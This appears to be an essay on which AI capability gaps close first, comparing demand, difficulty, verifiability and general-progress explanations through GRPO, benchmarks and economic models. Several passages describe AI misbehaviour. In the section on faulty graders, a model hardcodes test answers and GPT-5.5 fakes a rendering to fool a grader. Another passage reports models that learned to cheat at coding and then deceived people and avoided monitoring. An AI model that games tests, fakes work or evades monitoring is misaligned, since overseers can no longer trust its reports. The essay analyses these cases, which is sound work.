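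Investors spent heavily on laundry-folding robots only after the chance of success (*p* in the developer's rule) had risen, though a supporter of the payment view could say that robots couldn't fold laundry until investors spent enough. Families wanted the robot just as much in 2006 as in 2026. But by 2026, large pretrained models had worked for language and robot makers had begun to adapt them, so spending a billion dollars on chore videos became a reasonable bet.

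Differences between chores also favour the difficulty view, because similar demand did not produce similar progress. Laundry folding and kitchen cleaning are the two chores that consumers most want a home robot to do. In February, Rivière and Denain classed basic laundry as "validated in lab", meaning that a company could consider real use, but found that no robot could clean a whole kitchen. They put cooking at an even earlier stage because robots had demonstrated only parts of it.

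The case therefore still supports the view, but more narrowly than it did a few years ago. Difficulty explains the decades of waiting and the order in which chores are becoming possible, but a hard task may not stay hard once a suitable method exists and somebody pays for the data.

### Learning on the job

A second case is that language models don't learn permanently from their work, and the reward for fixing this would be enormous. Patel estimated in December 2025 that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times the revenue of AI laboratories at the time.

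Narayanan would explain much of that difference by the slow spread of new technology. Patel disagrees, arguing that a skilled immigrant can start useful work almost at once, and that an AI model with the same abilities would be even easier to take on because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. An employer also wouldn't risk a bad hire, since every copy of a tested model is the same. This is a strong reason to think that the models lack some ability, although Patel underrates the legal and security checks a company might require before letting software read everything.

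The ARC-AGI-3 results help show which ability is lacking. GPT-6 Astra could learn an unfamiliar game quickly within a session, but it did much worse when it could carry forward only its own notes. An employee with the equivalent problem would come to work each morning with yesterday's notes and no memory of writing them.

Patel predicted that laboratories would release an early form of continual learning (learning that continues after training) during 2026, and that matching people at it would take another five to ten years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that models lack basic learning abilities. He writes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". Video editing is paid work that people do entirely on a computer, so neither a lack of customers nor the limits of robotics explains that failure.

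Memory is a less settled case than laundry. Developers have worked on it in its present form for only a few years, and they haven't agreed on a test for whether a model learns as well as a new employee.

### The lesson of computer vision

Critics of the difficulty view can point to computer vision, which researchers also found hard until it improved suddenly around 2012. Perhaps a "hard" problem is just one for which nobody has found the right method yet.

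Hardware was part of the change, as Narayanan argues, but methods continued to matter. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms contributed roughly as much as more computing to progress on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Most of the new algorithms let researchers reach the same performance with less computing, so the two kinds of progress reinforced each other.

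This history fits the difficulty view well, because the gap narrowed when researchers had better tools, with no comparable jump in demand. But it also shows a problem with using difficulty to make long-range forecasts. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne treated the limits of one method as limits of computers when they wrote that what computers could do depended on programmers' ability to write explicit rules for every situation. Erdil cites this in his Epoch AI essay as a forecast that deep learning overturned within a decade.

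A rating of difficulty should therefore name the method it assumes. "Hard for a robot that starts learning from nothing" was a fair description of laundry folding, but it stopped being useful when robot makers adopted large-scale pretraining.

### When a better method might arrive

Erdil has tried to estimate how long the search for better learning algorithms could take. He reasons that evolution found the brain's algorithms with less than 10⁴⁵ operations, a ceiling that comes from the physical limits on computation over the history of life. By early 2025, people had spent somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI. Suppose that the total needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between what they had spent and the ceiling. If total spending grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three more powers of ten. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of success is

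*3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%*

Erdil halves this to 10% because the model might be wrong, then says the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 is probably higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how much the estimate depends on a guess about the search. Someone who thought researchers could search far more cleverly than evolution would get a much higher probability.

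Patel now thinks something like that. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would figure out how to build that ability. In November 2026 he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The speed of progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Models had made important discoveries without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields, and Patel believes those abilities matter even less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know which changes improve training. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came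 from Anthropic's use of AI.

Patel still claims that an ability is missing, but he has changed his mind about how soon somebody, or some model, will supply it. Erdil is more doubtful that AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of computing and real-world data. He gives around a 20% chance that such a process will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

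## The view that gaps close where success can be checked

The verifiability view holds that a clear measure of success matters more than market size. This would explain why laboratories want training tasks that are quantifiable as well as valuable. The main argument for the view is based on how reinforcement learning works.

### Learning from graded attempts

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The grader scores each attempt, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the words in above-average attempts more likely and the words in below-average attempts less likely.

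The scores are the only information about quality that the process uses. The following example uses the simple subtraction in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), with a model making 64 attempts.

| Correct attempts | Average score | Signal for each correct attempt | Signal for each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 64 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 of 64 | 0.031 | +0.969 | −0.031 |
| 64 of 64 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average, so there is no signal. If two succeed, each correct attempt has 31 times as much influence as each wrong one.

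If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts gives no signal is

*pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ*

according to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026). For 64 attempts, that comes to 14% when *p* is 3%, 27% when *p* is 2%, and 94% when *p* is 0.1%. This is why buyers of training environments ask for tasks that the current model already solves 2% or 3% of the time.

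Researchers have found ways to train models on problems they fail to solve. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every wrong answer a fixed penalty instead of comparing it with the average, so a group of failures still pushes the model away from what it tried. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the start of a known solution and lets it finish. But the penalty helps only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and the second method works only if someone has already solved the problem. Both methods also need a grader that can identify correct answers.

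### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model has to repair a program that calculates sales tax, and the grader runs ten tests. The model can't do the repair, but in one of its 64 attempts it writes code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The grader gives this attempt a 1, so it has 63 times as much influence on training as each of the others. After more rounds, the model uses this trick most of the time, which raises its score even though it still can't repair the program.

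A faulty grader therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, where few honest successes compete with the trick. Partial credit can cause a similar problem. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO rewards a wrong answer if it scores above its group's average. If four wrong answers score −0.9, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.2, the average is −0.7, so training makes the last answer more likely.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a real job on which an AI's output could fool a weak grader. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't a rendering of it. A grader would have to open the 3D file to catch this. This happened in a test, but if it had happened in training, a grader that looked only at the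 picture would have rewarded the fake.

### Toner's four sources of unevenness

In an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave four reasons why AI may remain uneven. One was verification. Toner's examples of tasks that are hard to score include planning an event and choosing children's summer camps. A parent choosing camps has to consider dates, reviews and where the children's friends are going. This takes no great intellect, but a program to score the result would be hard to write.

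Another reason is that some jobs depend on information that is hard to paste into a model. A code base is already text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to use several awkward university websites, work out which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. A system built to do this for Georgetown might be of little use anywhere else.

Toner also distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Nobody on a research team is trying to trick the team's own AI, but a system on the open web may face hackers, and a military system has an enemy that wants it to fail.

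The last reason is physical work. Machines can already mix and test some new materials, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments by hand and works out why they don't fit. Robots have since become more capable, but cost is a large obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

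Toner accepts that AI may improve in all four areas and eventually surpass people at most things. The talk is about the order in which abilities arrive and how far apart they are. The list complicates the usual example for the verifiability view, which is programming. Code can be tested automatically, but it is also easy to paste into a model and requires no physical work, so we can't tell from rapid progress in programming which of these advantages mattered most.

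### Measurability-biased technical change

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI will cause "measurability-biased technical change". It predicts that pay for any fully measurable task will fall towards the cost of the computing needed to do it, however much training the task once required, and that work that is hard to measure will become more valuable. This differs from the "skill-biased" change that economists have long described, in which technology replaces routine work while education protects people's wages.

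Their model compares two costs. The first is the cost of automating a task:

*cost to automate = H ÷ [K × (A + P)]*

*H* stands for how much someone would have to measure to get the task right, *K* for computing power, *A* for public knowledge and *P* for private data. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task.

The other is the cost of verifying the result:

*cost to verify = w × t ÷ S*

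Here *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. Take an expert who earns $200 an hour and has an experience score of 10 (both figures are invented). If it takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, to see whether a bug fix worked, verifying it costs $2. If it takes five years, or 43,800 hours, to see whether an investment in a start-up was right, verifying it costs $876,000. The larger figure reflects the cost of being responsible for a possible mistake for five years, not of spending five years checking.

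A company automates a task when automation costs less than a worker's wage, and verifies the result when the check is worth more to the company than it costs. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four combinations.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

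More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but doesn't make human experts cheaper or quicker. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies to use AI for more and more work that nobody can afford to check. They call long-term tasks such as corporate strategy "dangerously easy to fake", because an AI system can improve the quarterly figures or write a persuasive report while the failure stays hidden for years.

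The model differs from the verifiability view in that it concerns people checking finished work, whereas reinforcement learning needs checks during training. Under the model, AI could become good at a task that people lack the resources to verify, although the warning about faking suggests that some of this skill would be superficial.

The model is also hard to use for forecasting because nobody has an independent way to measure *H*. If a forecaster decides that a task had a low *H* only after AI has learned to do it, the low *H* doesn't explain why AI learned it. The delay *t* is more useful, since anyone can estimate how long it takes to find out whether a bug fix or an investment worked.

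### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

If people work on what they can check, public benchmarks should favour checkable work over valuable work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 AI agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. The researchers took a sample that preserved each benchmark's variety and had GPT-5 match every sampled task to the kinds of work listed in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was around 90%. The researchers then compared the results with employment and pay across 1,016 occupations.

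The benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, a field with only 7.6% of US jobs. They rarely cover other fields with a lot of computer work.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The range of skills is narrow too. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs require it.

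Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" drives the choice of tasks more than employment or economic value does. Benchmark makers prefer fields where they can easily write instructions and check results. This is a problem for the payment view, because management is both well paid and highly digital.

However, the study didn't measure how easy each field is to check, so the role of convenience is inferred from the mismatch. Benchmark makers may also choose programming because they understand it, or because better programming can speed up other work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

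Public benchmarks are also a poor guide to what laboratories spend on training, because a laboratory can buy thousands of office tasks without telling anyone, and a university team can publish a benchmark with no customer in mind. Barber and Denain's interviews suggested that demand for office tasks was growing quickly, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents its new models as "a new standard for professional work". Management may get much more attention inside the laboratories than in public tests.

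Wages also don't show how much customers would pay for AI. Part of a manager's salary is for taking responsibility, which a company may not want to hand to software. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a limited number of sectors, and argues that benchmark makers shouldn't choose tasks according to each sector's share of the economy. The paper's benchmark covers 11 fields, including software engineering, chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12% when the benchmark was released. If the paper is right about revenue, there is a commercial case for the focus on programming but not for the neglect of law.

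A better test would compare tasks that are equally easy to check. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) comes close, with 480 questions about 116 occupations. Every question has an answer in an official or professional source, so all are easy to score. Yet the leading models correctly answered about 78% to 80% of the questions about healthcare practitioners, compared with 36% to 43% for office and administrative jobs. Ease of scoring can't explain this difference, but models may have seen more medical text, or developers may have put more effort into medicine.

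### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two newer benchmarks cover a wider range of paid work. For OpenAI's GDPval, experts write tasks from their own occupations, and graders compare a model's work with an expert's. Wang and colleagues count only 220 tasks in it, but it covers more kinds of work than almost any other benchmark they studied. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the best GDPval scores were above 70 and close to the test's ceiling.

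A high score doesn't mean that AI can take over these occupations. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. In a real job, someone has to find the right documents and work out what the client wants before starting.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used complete freelance projects instead. Their 240 projects include animation, architecture and product design. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. By summer 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

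Newer models have made further progress on office work but still fall short of professionals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Even the Remote Labor Index is skewed towards work that is easy to check. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people and work whose results evaluators would have to wait for, such as improving a website's search ranking. The index therefore provides little evidence about the tasks that AI should learn last if the verifiability view is right.

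Some of its results also go against that view. The Center for AI Safety reports that models can finish digital art in minutes but still can't transcribe music, even though a transcription is much easier to mark right or wrong than a piece of art. A likely explanation is that models can learn to make images from the vast number of existing pictures, without graded attempts. Being able to check success matters most for skills that developers have to teach through reinforcement learning.

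### Verifiability as a part of difficulty

In the developer's rule, the price of a grader is part of *C*, and a grader that models can fool reduces *p*. Verifiability is therefore one part of difficulty rather than a separate cause, but a task that is easy to check can still be hard to do. A prediction of tomorrow's stock prices can be checked perfectly and for free a day later, but making an accurate one is still extremely hard. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, yet robots took decades to learn to fold one.

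Verifiability can also raise *V*. Customers will pay more for work they can check, and a public score brings prestige. If gaps close sooner on checkable tasks, this may be partly because developers have more to gain from closing those gaps.

Checkability is still worth rating separately, because most other parts of difficulty are much harder to estimate in advance. Before AI can do a task, a forecaster can ask how much it costs to check an attempt, how often experts agree and how long the result takes to appear.

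### Buying graders for vague tasks

If a gap stays open because there is no grader, a developer might pay for one, most directly by hiring people. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and needs half an hour to judge each attempt, judging 64 attempts at a task costs $1,920, and doing this five times costs $9,600. That is four times the $2,400 that computing might cost for the same training. For 2,000 tasks, the specialists would cost about $19 million, which a laboratory could afford for a valuable occupation but not for every small job.

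A cheaper method is to have experts define good work once and let an AI model apply their criteria. Li and colleagues did this for 130 tasks in 35 occupations, using 4,631 yes-or-no criteria. An AI judge could mark a full run for less than $2, and its scores were very close to those of another AI judge that cost about 20 times as much. This suggests that people can pay to make a good deal of vague professional work scorable by a computer. But Li and colleagues chose only duties they thought they could evaluate, and agreement between two AI judges doesn't prove that either agrees with a human expert. Catalini and colleagues warn that a model may miss another model's mistakes because both have the same blind spots.

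Checklists work less well when quality is a matter of taste. Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could meet every item on a list and still look unprofessional, so they asked people for an overall judgment. The Center for AI Safety later built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models' projects. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people must have rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. If a developer had used this judge for training, most of the rewards would have gone to unacceptable work.

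The same judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. This is encouraging, because GRPO depends on how attempts compare, and saying which of two designs is better is often easier than giving either a score. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines comparisons with checklists to grade projects that represent several weeks of office work. But ranking models by their average performance is easier than ranking 64 similar attempts at one design, and training will reinforce the least bad attempts even if all 64 are bad.

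Money helps least when results take years to appear. Even enormous demand for an AI business strategist would not make real results arrive sooner. A developer would need 64 companies and five years to grade 64 attempts at a five-year strategy by their actual results. A simulated market would give an answer in hours, but the model would learn what works in the simulation, even where its designers were wrong about customers and competitors.

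## The view that general progress closes gaps nobody worked on

On the general-progress view, most capability gaps close as a by-product of training on something else. If models learned business strategy this way, a developer wouldn't need to grade five-year strategies or find customers for them. The invented sundial reader would have cost more to build than it was worth. But if the next general-purpose model can read sundials anyway, nobody has to decide whether to build one, and neither its cost nor its value affects when the gap closes.

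### Skills that come with prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques for particular abilities harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. In his view, AI only looks like a collection of such techniques.

Predicting text takes many skills. A model has to multiply to guess the number after "three coffees at $4 each came to", and it needs some idea of how people take offence to guess what an insulted friend will say next. A developer who trains a better predictor therefore gets some improvement in both skills without working on either specifically.

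The best argument for this view is the number of skills that models have. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) note in *Data-Driven Automation* that one pretrained model can answer questions on subjects from computer security to business ethics. No developer could have paid for separate training in every subject.

Training on one task can also help with others. Practice at repairing programs may make a model better at running a shop, since both involve planning and recovering from mistakes. If most tasks depend mainly on shared skills, then a task's difficulty and the financial incentive to work on it hardly affect whether its gap closes.

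### The fall in pretraining loss

If general ability comes from prediction, skill at prediction should be a good measure of general progress. Developers call this measure pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take some text, note the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. For a model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, the loss is

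*(0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3 = 1.07*

A perfect predictor would score zero.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses are simple averages per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

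Most of the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss happened quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

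*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that this was a one-time catch-up by OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power it already had. If so, it may not be a sign that many gaps are about to close together.

Anthropic's figures fit that explanation fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier models had kept improving while OpenAI's had barely improved. The two companies used different test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also raises doubts about the measurement itself, noting that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

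### From loss to single tasks

Even an accurate loss figure would be a poor guide to any particular gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

One reason is that loss is an average. Suppose a model's average loss on 1,000 tokens falls by 0.01. The model may have become slightly better at predicting all of them. Or its loss may have fallen by 1 on each of ten tokens that need a particular skill, such as working out a date, and stayed the same on the other 990. The average falls by the same amount in both cases, but the model has learned to work out dates only in the second.

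OpenAI's test data is also all code, which may make recent models look better than they are, because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with 19 downloadable models. Models that were better at predicting code were generally also better at predicting web pages and other text. This is good evidence for broad improvement in prediction, but a model could predict all three kinds of text well and still misjudge whether a car will fit into a parking space.

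A bigger limitation is that loss measures only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's index of overall capability shows how much that later stage can add. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

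| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 was the best predictor, but o1 and o3 were more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

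Ivanov estimated that about half of the progress in downloadable models (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year in total. The share may differ for the leading laboratories' private models.

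In the reverse case, OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in either the Epoch index or METR's own. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why loss and benchmark scores move separately.

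### Whether practice in mathematics and code carries over

Reinforcement learning supports the general-progress view only if it improves skills that developers didn't train. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to rely on reinforcement learning. But the index consists of benchmarks, and benchmark makers favour computing and mathematics, so the score could have risen faster because laboratories trained on those subjects.

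People close to the work disagree about how far the benefits of general progress spread. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that better coding can improve a model's general reasoning and that there is "evidence of some transfer", though he would like much more. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) quotes Zhengdong Wang, who thinks larger models used to bring several new abilities at once, whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

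Farboodi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Yang and co-authors fine-tuned models on examples of one classification task and tested them on others. Fine-tuning helped with the same kind of task on unfamiliar material, but results on different kinds of task were less consistent.

The clearest sign that reinforcement learning has effects beyond the tasks it trains concerns bad behaviour. 极客慢生活 reports that in November 2025 Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring, even in situations unlike any in their training. But habits may spread more easily than skills. A model trained on a great deal of text about lying can already lie, and reinforcement learning may only make it do so more often. Making existing behaviour more frequent wouldn't give a model the ability to transcribe music.

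Games are a useful test because people can invent new ones. GPT-6.2's perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence for the general-progress view, since a model that knew only the games in its training should have failed. However, the test had a large prize and a public ranking, so laboratories had good reason to train on similar puzzles. Reed's example against the view is that Claude writes well about Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online, but isn't very good at playing it. This is Reed's impression from May 2026 rather than a measured result.

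### How data could spread through an economy

*Data-Driven Automation* turns the idea of spillover into an economic model. The economy consists of many tasks, and either people or AI can do each one. Every time somebody does a task, the work leaves behind data that AI can learn from, such as call transcripts or a law firm's old cases. More data makes AI more productive at the task:

*AI's productivity = f × (useful data)^η*

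Here *f* measures how well AI can use data on that task, and *η* (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. If *η* is 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by only 15%, and doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data.

Suppose first that data on one task is useless for every other. Whether AI eventually takes over all tasks then depends on how easily buyers can replace one task's output with another's. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). At a *σ* of 5, a 1% rise in the relative price of one task's output cuts the relative amount that people buy by about 5%. Farboodi and colleagues prove that AI eventually takes over every task if

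*σ ≤ 1 ÷ η*

With *η* at 0.2, the limit is 5. Below it, people keep doing the tasks that AI does badly, because nothing else can substitute for them. Their work produces the data AI lacks, so they are in effect training their replacements. Above the limit, buyers switch to whatever AI already does well. Those tasks then attract more computing and produce more data, which widens their lead. If tasks also differ enough in how well AI can use their data, some stay with people permanently.

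Spillovers remove this condition. A task's useful data then includes data from other tasks, weighted by how much it helps. If data from every task can reach every other task, directly or through a chain of related ones, and none of the links is vanishingly weak, AI eventually automates all of them, whatever *σ* and *η* are. This is the purest case of the general-progress view, because it includes tasks with little data of their own.

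"Eventually" can be a very long time. The share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to

*time^(−η ÷ (1 − η))*

With *η* at 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so the share of tasks people do halves each time the total time elapsed grows 16-fold. If people still did 20% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 10% after 160 years and 5% after 2,560. In simulations with spillovers, automation is faster at first but finishes just as slowly. These results assume a fixed amount of capital, which includes computers and robots. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital grow in a simpler version where all tasks are alike, automation finishes in finite time.

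In this model, a person may keep doing a task that AI could do if using AI would be too expensive. The slow finish is therefore a forecast about jobs, not capability gaps.

### Core and periphery

Some tasks can wait a long time even at the start. Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a data-rich core, such as software, and a periphery that learns little from it. AI takes over the core first. Peripheral tasks then have to compete with it for computing, and AI begins to do them only when its productivity there reaches

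*[(L × α) ÷ (K × (1 − α))]^(1 ÷ σ) × (core productivity)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)*

*L* is the amount of labour, *K* the amount of capital and *α* the core's share of tasks. If *σ* is greater than 1, this threshold rises as AI gets better at core tasks.

The delay is easier to see in a simplified example where half of all tasks are in the core, labour equals capital, and *σ* is 2. The example also assumes that AI uses data equally well everywhere and that peripheral tasks have almost no data of their own. Under the formula, AI then starts on peripheral tasks when the amount of useful data there reaches the square root of the amount in the core.

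| Share of core data that helps the periphery | Core data needed before AI starts on the periphery |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 units |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million units |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million units |

In the middle row, for example, a core with a million units passes on 1,000, the square root of a million. Each tenfold weakening of the link multiplies the data needed by 100. All three peripheries are connected to the core, so AI will reach all of them, but a forecaster who knew only that could not predict when.

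Stronger learning within the core can make the wait longer. If each unit of core data became four times as useful for core tasks but no more useful elsewhere, the figure in the middle row would rise from 1 million units to 4 million. The core would also produce data faster, so the wait in years could grow or shrink, depending on which effect was larger.

Incentives matter here even though no developer targets the periphery. Programming is a plausible core today partly because customers pay for it. If customers paid for different things, the core would be different and other tasks would benefit first. Companies also have no reason to consider how their data benefits others.

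The model can't show how strong spillovers are, and Farboodi and colleagues say computer scientists still dispute this. It also assumes that data is mainly a by-product of work, whereas AI companies currently pay specialists to produce it for tasks that models can't yet do. Farboodi and colleagues expect this to be a temporary start-up problem, but it may be most of what matters for forecasting which gaps will close in the next three years.

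### Practice that nobody has recorded

Reed thinks the links between tasks are very weak. *The Goodhart Singularity* argues against the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce an AI that is better than people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

The argument starts from the claim that people need practice to get good at most things. For most tasks, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because a program on the internet is the work itself. There is no comparable archive of negotiations between company founders and investors.

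Reed argues that even if future models learn from far fewer examples, as people do, this won't help where there are no examples at all. Simulated practice requires someone to know what success looks like. Even in programming, where automatic tests are common, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. And some information doesn't exist until people act. A simulation can't reveal which of two products customers will prefer if they haven't seen either.

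Reed concludes that models will acquire most skills only by doing real work across the economy. This is close to the Farboodi model, in which data also comes from work, but the two differ on how much data from one task helps with another. To say there is "no data" is too strong for most tasks. Negotiation, for example, involves arithmetic, persuasion and reading contracts, and models have plenty of data on all three. But if the hard part is knowing when to stop talking, a model could be good at all three and still negotiate badly.

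Reed's reply to the possibility that AI could learn on the job is less convincing. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop a good learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But the test problems might not need to cover the whole economy. A method that worked on hundreds of varied and unfamiliar games might also work in an office, and a company could cheaply test it there.

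### Testing tasks that were absent from training

The best way to settle this would be to test models on tasks that were certainly absent from their training. Suppose a developer tests two successive models on tasks it trained them for and on equally difficult tasks it didn't. Scores on the trained tasks rise from 40% to 70%. If scores on the other tasks rise from 40% to 65%, general progress accounts for most of the improvement. If they rise only to 43%, most of the improvement comes from training for specific tasks.

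A developer could run a more precise experiment by taking two copies of one pretrained model, giving one reinforcement learning in mathematics and code only, and testing both on music transcription, event planning and a newly invented board game. Any difference in their results would have to come from the extra training. Comparing two commercial models can't isolate that effect because they differ in so many other ways.

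Outsiders can't easily run either test, since only the developer knows what the model was trained on. They can write new tasks after a model's release and keep them secret, but a new task may still closely resemble thousands of old ones. So before seeing any scores, testers should also rate how similar each task is to known training material. If improvement falls off slowly as tasks become less familiar, forecasters can largely ignore who is paying for which capabilities. If it falls off steeply, a gap far from mathematics and code will probably stay open until somebody works on it directly.

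## What other industries show about demand and invention

AI companies rarely reveal what they tried to build and then abandoned, so it is hard to tell from AI alone whether demand closes capability gaps. Economists have better records for older industries, where they can compare decades of patents or clinical trials with changes in what customers would pay.

Most of this research tests induced innovation, the hypothesis that prices and market size influence what people invent. Economists also distinguish demand pull, where demand from buyers leads people to invent, from technology push, where new knowledge makes inventions possible. The payment view relies on demand pull, while the difficulty view relies on technology push.

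### Why a price would steer inventors

The British economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. If wages rise faster than the price of machinery, for example, inventors will look for ways to save labour.

W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that a firm wants to cut its total costs and has no reason to care which cost it cuts. A dollar saved on fuel is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, even right after a pay rise. William Fellner and Paul Samuelson made similar objections in the 1960s.

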